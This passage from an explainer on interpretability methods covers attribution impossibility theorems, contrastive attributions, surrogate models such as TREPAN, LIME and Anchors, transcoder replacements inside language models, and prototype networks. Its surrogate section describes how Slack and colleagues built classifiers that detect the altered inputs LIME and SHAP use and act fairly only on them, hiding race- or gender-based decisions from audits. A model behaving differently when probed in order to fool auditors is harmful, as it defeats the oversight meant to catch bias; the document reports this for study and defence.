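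The conditional version can give credit to a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. An auditor who suspects that a postcode stands in for race may want this. But the scores also depend on which features are included. Suppose the lender records both monthly and annual income and uses the "and" rule. Either income figure determines the other, so late payments and the two incomes get −⅓ each. Late payments' share of the blame falls from half to a third, although the lender's decisions haven't changed.

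The interventional version never credits a feature the model doesn't use, but it runs the model on impossible combinations of feature values. If debt-to-income ratio is also a feature, the method will try Dina's income with Ana's debt and Ana's old ratio. A model's output on such inputs is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. Kumar and colleagues describe how Dylan Slack and others exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations looked fair.

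### A limit on what attributions can reveal

The "and" and "or" rules might seem like a contrived pair. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs exist for nearly any question about how a flexible model responds to a change in a feature. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores for all features sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], where the average is over the baseline.
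- Linearity: if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score is the one it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both.

The setting is a test. A user wants to know what the output does when feature j moves by up to δ in either direction, and has two candidate answers, say "it rises" and "it falls". The user sees only the attribution and picks one. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

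specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a specificity of ½ and a sensitivity of ½, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around x, and the baseline must have some weight outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

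A model with one feature shows why the proof works. Suppose the model uses only income, Ana earns 40, the baseline is Dina's 50, and the user asks about incomes between 38 and 42. By completeness, the attribution is f(40) − f(50). If the model rises between 38 and 42, it can keep rising, which makes the attribution negative, or turn and fall steeply before 50, which makes it positive. If the model falls between 38 and 42, the attribution can also have either sign. So any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near Ana. Linearity extends the argument to models with other inputs, because it stops the method from giving credit to inputs the model ignores.

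The argument doesn't hold if the user knows the model is linear, because the slope near Ana is then the slope everywhere. It also doesn't hold for the gradient, which uses no baseline and correctly describes a small enough change. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients stay unreliable however small the change is, because the baseline is still far away.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, and the methods may do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They moved one feature by up to 10% of its range and tested whether each method could identify if raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Integrated Gradients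 did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum rather than zero, but nobody could have known that beforehand. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, though each feature was a single pixel, which few people want to know about individually.

Their alternative is to ask the model directly. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, then a bump of height ε has to be at least 2ε/L wide, and n random queries within a distance δ will find it with probability

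1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in output, five queries find the change 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can act together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features. Ana needs only three queries. The score is 5 with two late payments, 15 with one and 25 with none, which answers her question better than any attribution could.

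### The case for the axioms

Defenders of these methods point to the properties they satisfy. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) holds that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes completeness as a full accounting of the change in output. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), among methods that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores sum to the output, an absent feature has no impact, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

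The first argument seems right but limited. Completeness gives Ana's −20 against Dina a definite meaning, which is consistent with the theorem, but the number doesn't show what Ana should change.

The uniqueness argument is weaker than it sounds, because different sets of reasonable conditions lead to different methods. Take f(a, b) = a × b², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The output is 1. Shapley values give each feature ½, while Integrated Gradients gives ⅓ to a and ⅔ to b. Both methods are complete and use the same baseline, and each has its own uniqueness theorem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof for Integrated Gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Kumar and colleagues quote game theorists who call the Shapley additivity axiom "mathematically convenient".

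Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to show that a formula captures an everyday idea. One is to derive it from properties that anyone would demand. The other is to show that independent attempts to define the idea are equivalent, as happened with several definitions of "computable". Attribution formulas have been derived in the first way, but independent attempts to define attribution have not turned out to be equivalent.

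Critics also object to the scores that the axioms produce. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which Shapley values give zero to a feature relevant to the prediction and a nonzero score to an irrelevant one. These Shapley values are exact, so better approximation wouldn't fix the problem.

Retraining a model can also change how its features rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two correlated features with equal effects. For any model in which one ranks higher, there is an equally accurate model in which the other does, and in the paper's simulations the order flipped about half the time. The ranking can be stable if the effects differ enough. Anyone who plans to publish a ranking can easily check this by retraining the model a few times.

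### Attributions with a stated foil

So far the foil has been an input, such as Dina or an average applicant, but for a classifier it can be another output class. A classifier usually computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. An ordinary attribution explains the chosen class's logit, while a contrastive one explains that logit minus the foil's.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply this to text classifiers. The last layer of the network holds a vector w for each class, and the logit is the dot product of w with h, the network's internal representation of the text. The gap between fact and foil is therefore u·h, where u = w(fact) − w(foil). Only the part of h that lies along u affects the choice between the two, so they keep that part and discard the rest:

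contrastive representation = (u·h / u·u) × u

They then remove a word or concept and measure how far the fact's share of the combined probability of the fact and the foil falls. If the fact and the foil had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 before the removal and 0.3 and 0.3 after, the share falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so the effect is 0.25.

They tried this on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral. Such models are known to take a shortcut, tending to answer "follows" when all the main words of the second sentence appear in the first. Removing information about this overlap had an effect of 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil and only 0.006 with "contradicts". The overlap therefore mainly helps the model rule out "neutral", which a single importance score would not have shown.

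A language model chooses its next word from tens of thousands, so the foil matters even more. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary attribution tends to highlight the preceding word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing". The contrastive version highlights "dog" to explain why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" to explain why it chose "barking" rather than "walking". This requires only a small change to the method, which now takes the gradient of the difference between the two words' logits, or deletes an input word and measures how much that difference shrinks.

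On pairs of sentences in which a known word decides the grammar, the contrastive scores found that word more reliably than the ordinary ones, which didn't always beat random scores. Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Explanations improved their guesses slightly, from 61% correct with no explanation to 63 to 64% with ordinary attributions and 65 to 66% with contrastive ones.

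Contrastive attributions add less when there are few alternatives. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found almost perfect agreement between contrastive and ordinary attributions when there were only two classes, probably because evidence for one is also evidence against the other. With five medical occupations, people asked a contrastive question marked about four words per biography instead of eight. But the model's contrastive attributions matched the human choices no better than its ordinary ones. This is evidence against the claim that contrastive attributions are more humanlike, but it doesn't show whether they describe the model better.

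*Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports that its contrastive method beat its competitors on models up to Llama-2, in tests that remove words in order of their scores and track the output. The hardest test so far is *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used real benchmark failures instead of tidy examples. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models and looked in each for the first wrong token (a word or piece of one) and a foil, an alternative token that would have put the model back on a correct path. Only about a fifth of the failures had both.

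Within that fifth, attributions to the input showed a recognisable pattern in most failures at following instructions, acting as an agent and writing code. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. For example, one model used a comma after being told not to, and the word "commas" in the prompt had hardly counted against that choice, whereas in a larger model it clearly did. Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was typically enough to change the wrong choice, which is better evidence for the attributions than a plausible-looking heatmap. Many of the mathematical errors stayed unexplained, including a wrong digit after a calculation of 1.0175 to the power of 20, where the problem was presumably in the arithmetic rather than in any word of the prompt.

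These results may not hold for other models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions vary with the task and the model.

### Misuse, and when to use scores

The most common sign of misuse is a chart that doesn't name its baseline. Another is advice based on whether a feature's importance is positive, negative or zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Bordt and colleagues warn against misreading zeros in this way.

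People also tend to accept a ranking because it looks sensible. Kumar and colleagues cite an observation of a corporate data science team, where managers called a model useful because its top features matched their business intuitions. When some features looked wrong, a data scientist reminded them that models don't process data as people do. A ranking used this way doesn't test the model, because a match with intuition counts in the model's favour and a mismatch is excused.

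Feature importances are the right choice when the question is how much each feature contributes to the gap between a prediction and a baseline the reader would recognise, and when the model comes close to adding up separate effects. Permutation importance suits someone who wants to know which features a model depends on overall, provided they check for correlated features. The gradient suits questions about very small changes. A surprising score also gives a developer a quick lead on which of several hundred features to alter first when rerunning the model.

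## Surrogate models

Ana's feature importances were the same whether the lender required both a high enough income and few late payments or only one of the two. A surrogate model can show the difference because it has conditions that a person can read and apply. It is usually a small decision tree, list of rules or linear formula that an analyst fits to the outputs of a more complex model. A global surrogate imitates the complex model across all inputs, while a local surrogate does so only near one input.

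### Fitting a global surrogate

To build a global surrogate, one runs the complex model on a set of inputs, records its outputs, and trains a small tree or rule list to predict those outputs. The true outcomes play no part. One then compares the two models on inputs held back from the training:

fidelity = share of held-out inputs on which the surrogate and the model give the same output

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the model, not how accurate its predictions are. A surrogate that copies all of a bad model's predictions, including the mistakes, has perfect fidelity. If the output is a number, analysts often measure fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

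An early method of this kind was TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced in the 1990s. An ordinary tree algorithm has fewer training examples at each successive branch, so it chooses its lowest splits from a handful of cases. TREPAN avoids this by inventing new cases that satisfy a branch's conditions and asking the network to label them. In the experiments it considered at least 1,000 cases before every split. It always works next on the branch with the highest value of

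reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch. Its splits can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". The lender's "and" rule is then 2 of 2, and its "or" rule is 1 of 2.

On four datasets, TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, TREPAN's tree 81.8% and the C4.5 tree 71.0%. In a task about protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree used about 10 splits and C4.5's used 155, though TREPAN's splits were compound. Much of what the network had learned could therefore fit into a small tree that C4.5 hadn't found in the data.

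### A whole policy, and where it breaks

A tree covers every applicant, so a new loan officer could use one to predict what will happen to the next applicant, which a list of Ana's scores would not allow. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows where it fails can use it safely. They also describe a three-way trade-off between how simple a surrogate is, how many inputs it covers and how accurately it describes the model on those inputs.

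The rule "applicants with two or more late payments are never approved" is true of all four applicants in the table. But the lender approves someone with an income of 80, a debt of 10 and two late payments, who scores 80 − 10 − 20 = 50. The rule fails for anyone with two or more late payments whose income exceeds their debt by at least 50.

A surrogate can have high average fidelity and still be wrong about everyone in a small group, because the average counts every applicant equally. Suppose a surrogate rule predicts rejection for anyone with two or more late payments, but the model approves such applicants if their incomes are high enough. If 50 out of 1,000 applicants with two or more late payments have high enough incomes, the rule is right about the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%, but it is wrong about all 50. The rule could harm those 50 people, since they might not bother to apply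 if they expect to be rejected.

TREPAN's formula has the same weakness. A branch that 2% of cases reach, with a fidelity of zero, gets a priority of 0.02. A branch that half the cases reach, with a fidelity of 90%, gets 0.05, so TREPAN improves the larger branch first and may hit its size limit before it improves the smaller one. Anyone who relies on a surrogate should measure its fidelity separately for the groups where a mistake would be serious, and examine some cases where the two models disagree.

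### LIME: a line near one case

A local surrogate gives up the whole policy in the hope of being right about one case. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Describe the input x in components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make altered copies z, for example by deleting random words or greying out random patches.
3. Run the model f on each copy.
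4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from x and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Pick at most K components and fit a linear model g to the outputs, using those weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum measures how poorly g approximates f near x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by allowing g at most K nonzero weights.

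Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no line will be faithful if the model bends sharply even close to x, and suggest telling users how well the line fits. The choice of components can also rule out a good explanation. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the picture explains the label. Because the copies are random, the explanation is partly random too. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this noise, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the fitting involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

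### How near is near?

The width σ matters more than it might appear to. With Ana's income and debt held fixed, her score depends on late payments like this:

| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 25 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Ana has three late payments. A line through the scores for two, three and four late payments has a slope of 0. A line fitted to all seven scores with equal weights has a slope of about −2.9 and an R² of about 0.62. With LIME's weights, and copies that have 0 to 6 late payments, the slope is about −0.4 for a width of 1, −2.1 for 2 and −2.6 for 3. A chart would normally show one of these slopes without the width.

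The slopes of 0 and −2.9 are both correct, but over different ranges. The slope is 0 near Ana's current record because one more or one fewer late payment would not change her score. It is −2.9 over the whole range because scores tend to be lower when there are more late payments. Neither slope is much use to Ana if she wants to know how much a clean record would raise her score. It would add 20 points, whereas the line fitted over the whole range implies about 9.

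Checking the fit might not reveal the problem, since the flat line passes exactly through its three points. Fitting the line at several widths is a better check. If the slope changes a lot between widths, it is better to show the scores themselves.

### Anchors: a rule with marked limits

A reader of a LIME explanation also has to guess which other cases it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example of a film review that contains "not bad". LIME correctly finds that "not" made the model's verdict more positive, but a reader who applies this to "not good" will mispredict the verdict. They propose instead a rule, called an anchor, that almost guarantees the model's prediction wherever its conditions hold. In this example, the condition is that "not" and "bad" both appear.

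For a rule A that the input x satisfies, and altered inputs z drawn from some distribution,

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A

coverage(A) = probability that z satisfies A

The algorithm builds rules by adding one condition at a time. Among the rules that reach a set precision (95% in the experiments), it looks for the one with the most coverage. The table shows three candidate rules for Ana's decline, with the four applicants as the distribution.

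| Rule for "declined" | Applies to | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more late payments | Ana, Ben, Cara | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| The same, and debt above 10 | Ana, Cara | 1 | 1/2 |
| The same, and income of at most 40 | Ana, Cara | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rules look equally good here, but only the last is always true. Someone with an income of 80, a debt of 15 and two late payments satisfies the middle rule and gets approved with a score of 45. Precision and coverage both depend on the distribution, and four people are too few to include a high earner with late payments. In *The Shape of Explanations*, Mullins (2023) makes the related point that if nobody knows the distribution and a feature such as income has no upper limit, every rule that leaves income open covers an infinite region, so coverage can't rank them. Mullins recommends that rules put bounds on such features.

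An anchor gives conditions that are enough for an outcome, but Ana could easily misread it as advice. Reducing her debt to 10 would take her outside the last rule and get her a referral, but someone with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 is also outside the rule and is still declined. Anchors also become unwieldy near a decision boundary. When a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions.

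Anchors predict a model's output more accurately than LIME's linear models, but they apply to fewer cases. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied one explanation to a whole test set, on three datasets with three models each. When an anchor applied, it predicted the model's output correctly 93% to nearly 100% of the time, but anchors applied to only 1% to 29% of cases on average. Simulated users who applied LIME's linear model to every case were right 66% to 81% of the time.

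### Agreement for different reasons

Even perfect agreement on outputs doesn't show that a surrogate uses the same features as the model. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate the model well with a rule about race, which is not an input to the model.

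Rudin thinks this may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may depend on race only through age and criminal history. Its scores could still be worse for Black defendants on average, but removing race as an input wouldn't fix that if COMPAS doesn't use it.

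The opposite error, a surrogate that leaves out a feature the model does use, can be deliberate. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built the deceptive models mentioned earlier to produce it. In their setup LIME adds random noise to every feature, so a copy of Ana might have 2.6 late payments. They trained a classifier to distinguish real records from such copies and used it as a switch:

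- If the input looks real, decide by race or gender alone.
- If it looks like an altered copy, decide by a harmless feature.

Using data on reoffending, crime rates and German credit applicants, Slack and colleagues built models that based every decision about real people on race or gender, but not their decisions on the invented inputs that LIME and SHAP use. They report that neither method flagged race or gender as important. A company could do the same to get a biased model past a regulator. But an auditor who compared the model's decisions on real men and real women would still see the bias.

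### Why not use a readable model?

Besides arguing that any imperfect surrogate is wrong somewhere, Rudin gives other reasons to use readable models in high-stakes decisions. A judge who can't read a model can't combine it with other information. COMPAS, for example, doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know that. COMPAS also has more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of them, well over half of the forms contain an error. And when something goes wrong, people have to debug both the original model and the surrogate.

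An institution that has both models can run them on Ana's application and tell her whether they agree, so she knows whether hers is one of the 10% of cases the surrogate gets wrong. This answers the objection about outputs but not the one about reasons. Another reply is that outsiders can't choose the model. ProPublica could not have replaced COMPAS with something readable, but a court could have. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and she blames the market for courts still buying the proprietary model.

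In the most serious reply, which concerns accuracy, Ribeiro and colleagues argue that almost no readable rule system is suitable for text or images, because they have too many features. Rudin accepts that readability is harder to define for images but maintains that developers can build some forms of it into models without losing accuracy.

For tables of meaningful features, the evidence mostly supports Rudin's view. The TREPAN experiments found networks 3 to 13.5 percentage points more accurate than C4.5 trees, but C4.5 is old and better readable models now exist. In the heart-attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, a readable model performed almost as well as the best of the others. Reading a model can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results revealed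 errors in the data, and fixing them improved performance significantly.

Language models are harder to replace with readable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train neural networks that are easier to read, for instance by making their connections sparse, and treats readability as a matter of degree. Such a network is still much harder to read than a rule list that a loan officer could apply. A lender whose model uses three features should use a readable model. A surrogate makes more sense when nobody can yet build a readable replacement, or when the person asking for an explanation has no power to replace the model.

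### Replacement models inside language models

Since 2025, researchers have also built surrogates for the internal steps of language models. A language model passes the tokens of a text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes it at each token. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced the MLPs with a more readable network, called a cross-layer transcoder, and left attention unchanged.

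The transcoder has up to 10 million units for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with few units active at once, typically around a hundred per token. Many units respond to something recognisable, such as Copenhagen. The researchers call these units features, but they are internal signals, not inputs. Researchers can then trace which units led to an output. When the model was given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continued with "DAG", and the trace showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to units that promote those words' first letters.

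Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. With the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model, the two matched 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the share would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easier tokens.

To study a single prompt, researchers can freeze attention as it was in the original run and add a correction for the remaining error in each layer. The replacement model's output then matches the original's exactly, but because the corrections guarantee this, the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Rudin's objection therefore applies here too.

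They therefore disturbed the same internal signals in both models and compared the effects. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In another test, the influence of one unit on another in the trace had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first unit off. That is high enough for the traces to suggest hypotheses, which the researchers treat as still needing an experiment.

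The method doesn't explain attention, so it can't account for some behaviour. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The trace shows that "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to it because the word before it was "Aunt".

Later studies report closer agreement, though on different models and prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time on the prompts studied. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studied in an image generator, without corrections. Across 512 prompts, the pictures looked much the same as the originals, though they were not identical.

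Barez and colleagues are more cautious, and advise measuring fidelity again on the particular model and task before drawing strong conclusions from a trace. They note that most fidelity results for cross-layer transcoders come from small models and short texts, and that fidelity is higher for recalling facts and for grammar than for complex reasoning or arithmetic. Checking only whether the top token matches can also hide differences in the other tokens' probabilities. Training takes a lot of compute, roughly 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with 9 billion parameters. They found only a few later studies that had used the method.

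## Prototypes and other examples

A surrogate rule says what a model does with a range of cases. An example leaves the reader to work that out. If Ana asks why the lender declined her, the lender can show her Cara's application and outcome without mentioning any rule. "Explanation by example" can mean showing any of four things:

- A prototype is a typical case that stands for a group.
- A criticism is a case that the prototypes represent badly.
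- A nearest neighbour is the known case most like the one in question.
- An influential training case is one whose presence in the training data changed the output.

Prototypes and criticisms give an overview of a group, while nearest neighbours and influential cases help to explain a single output. A nearest neighbour may not be influential, and one unusual record can shift a model's predictions for people whose records are very different from it.

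### Which likeness counted?

Examples are useful for showing what a class looks like, and sometimes they expose a fault at once. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of image classifiers that use prototypes, reproduces one such case. A skin-lesion classifier had learned a prototype of the coloured patches that appear only in photographs of benign lesions. Anyone who sees that prototype can tell that the classifier is partly recognising the patches.

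The loan examples are harder to interpret. Ana can learn from Cara's case that the lender normally declines applications like hers, which may reassure her that nobody made a clerical error, but she can't learn why it declines them. Ben's referral is easier to misread, because nothing in his record shows that only his lower debt mattered.

It would help if the lender also showed Ana an applicant with the same income and debt but only two late payments, who scored 5 and was declined too. She could then see that her third late payment made no difference. Comparing two cases that differ in only one feature isolates that feature's effect, but real records seldom contain such pairs.

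The choice of example also depends on how one measures similarity. Cara is Ana's nearest neighbour if the measure includes income, debt and late payments, but without debt the nearest is Ben, whose income is the same as Ana's. A lender that leaves out debt would therefore show Ana Ben's referral instead of Cara's decline.

### MMD-critic: typical cases and the ones they miss

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced a method called MMD-critic that looks for prototypes first and criticisms second. It needs a kernel, which is a function that gives each pair of cases a similarity, here from 0 to 1. It then compares the whole dataset with a set of candidate prototypes, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

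MMD² = (average similarity within the data) − 2 × (average similarity between data and prototypes) + (average similarity within the prototypes)

The first term is the same for any choice of prototypes. The second lowers the distance when the prototypes resemble many cases, and the third raises it when they resemble each other. The algorithm starts with an empty list and keeps adding the case that lowers the distance most. Under certain conditions on the kernel, this greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction.

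The table shows the similarities for the four applicants, calculated with the kernel exp(−d²/200). Here d is the ordinary distance between two applicants, counting each late payment as 10, as in the lender's formula.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dina | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Ben | 0.37 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Cara | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
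| Dina | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.28 |

Cara has the highest average, so she is the first prototype. To find criticisms, the method computes for every other case

witness(x) = (average similarity of x to the data) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

and looks for values far from zero, in either direction. Ana's is 0.49 − 0.59 = −0.10, Ben's is −0.13 and Dina's is 0.22, so Dina is the criticism. With several criticisms to choose, an extra term favours a varied set. If the lender had asked for two prototypes instead of one, the second would have been Dina, so whether a case counts as typical depends partly on the length of the list.

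This calculation does not use the lender's decisions, so it summarises the applicants rather than the model. To describe a model, one can run the method separately on the cases that get each output, or measure similarity in the model's internal representation. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) extends the approach by giving each prototype a weight, showing which prototypes represent more of the data.

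The evidence that criticisms help people is weak. In the pilot study, four men assigned pictures of animals to one of six similar groups, such as red fox and kit fox. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen pictures and 56% with every picture available. Criticisms also slowed them down, from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes per question. Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk with the same title as the paper, listed the small number of participants among the open questions. The gap between 75% and 87.5% could easily be due to chance, given standard deviations of 20 to 41 percentage points. The result for random pictures suggests that a few examples help only if they are well chosen.

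### ProtoPNet: classifying by likeness to parts

MMD-critic chooses examples after the fact. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network that needs its examples to make a prediction. ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers describing each position.
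2. The network compares every position with each of its prototypes, which are lists of numbers of the same kind. There are ten for each of 200 species.
3. It converts each squared distance d² into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The score is high when d is near zero and falls towards zero as d grows.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the best match anywhere in the photograph.
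5. It adds up these scores with a weight for each, and predicts the species with the highest total.

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype head with a score of 6.499, and the wing matched a prototype wing with a score of 4.392.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes so that each training photograph has some part close to a prototype of its own species and no part close to those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest real part of a training photograph of that species, so that people can see it. The third refits the final weights and pushes those linking each prototype to other species towards zero, to avoid reasoning such as "it's a sparrow because it doesn't look like a gull".

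ProtoPNet lost little accuracy compared with ordinary networks. Across six underlying networks, it ranged from 3.5 percentage points worse than the ordinary version to 2.9 points better. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8% accuracy, close to the best models of the time, but a reader then has three times as many prototypes to look at.

### Likeness that people cannot see

ProtoPNet avoids Rudin's objection to explanations that are separate from the model, because its prediction is a sum of similarity scores. But the network computes those scores from its internal representations of the images, while a person reading the explanation compares the images themselves. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, used three ProtoPNets trained on the bird photographs to test whether the scores agree with the similarity people see.

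In one experiment, researchers added imperceptible noise to small areas of a photograph of a bird. A prototype of a bird's head then matched the stomach instead of the head, with a higher score than before. The network still named the right species, so someone checking only its predictions would not have noticed the change.

In the other experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if a team collected pictures from two sources. Test photographs of those species matched their prototypes strongly when compressed but got much lower scores when uncompressed, although the two versions looked almost identical to the human eye. The network had learned to use the compression marks, but its explanation still showed a patch of bird. The researchers illustrate both effects with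 selected photographs, which show that the effects happen but not how often. They also report that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

The highlighted location can also mislead. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that each position in the grid depends on the entire photograph, so a box around the beak doesn't mean that only the beak mattered.

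### Can people use the matches?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants, on two prototype methods and two kinds of heatmap. (This is Sunnie Kim, not Been Kim of MMD-critic.) One of the heatmaps was GradCAM, which colours the regions of an image that contributed to the predicted class.

In the first task, participants saw one prediction about a bird with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With GradCAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Participants therefore often failed to catch errors with an explanation in front of them. No group worked without explanations, so these figures don't prove that the explanations made anyone more trusting.

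In the second task, participants saw explanations for four possible species, without the names, and had to pick the right one, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. On birds that the model had classified correctly, participants reached 71.2% with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, and 33.8% with ProtoTree, which uses a series of yes-or-no decisions about prototype parts. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the task, and neither task supports a general claim that prototypes are easier to use than heatmaps.

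Participants also rated how similar the matched parts looked. Their ratings had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the two rank correlations were negative but not statistically significant.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE misrepresented how these models work by hiding the similarity scores and sorting the prototypes by class. It also objects that people do not reliably grade vague qualities on a fine scale. The first objection is fair, but showing everything might not have helped. HIVE's designers simplified the display because a full ProtoPNet explanation is among the most complex that any method produces, with ten prototypes, ten heatmaps and two columns of numbers per species.

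### Repairs to part-prototypes

Several methods try to show which kind of similarity mattered to the model. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet. According to Elhadri and colleagues, this can be done by altering a property such as colour and checking whether the prototype still responds. A later design, LucidPPN, separates colour from shape and texture. Another shows several patches for each prototype instead of one, so the reader can look for what they have in common, but still has to guess which property mattered.

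Other repairs change the prototypes themselves. A class's prototypes often repeat one another, so Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, cluster features from large general-purpose vision models to get distinct parts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) splits prototypes that match several different things, such as a wing in one photograph and a branch in another. Carmichael and colleagues restrict how much of the photograph each position can draw on, so that a highlighted part is where the information came from.

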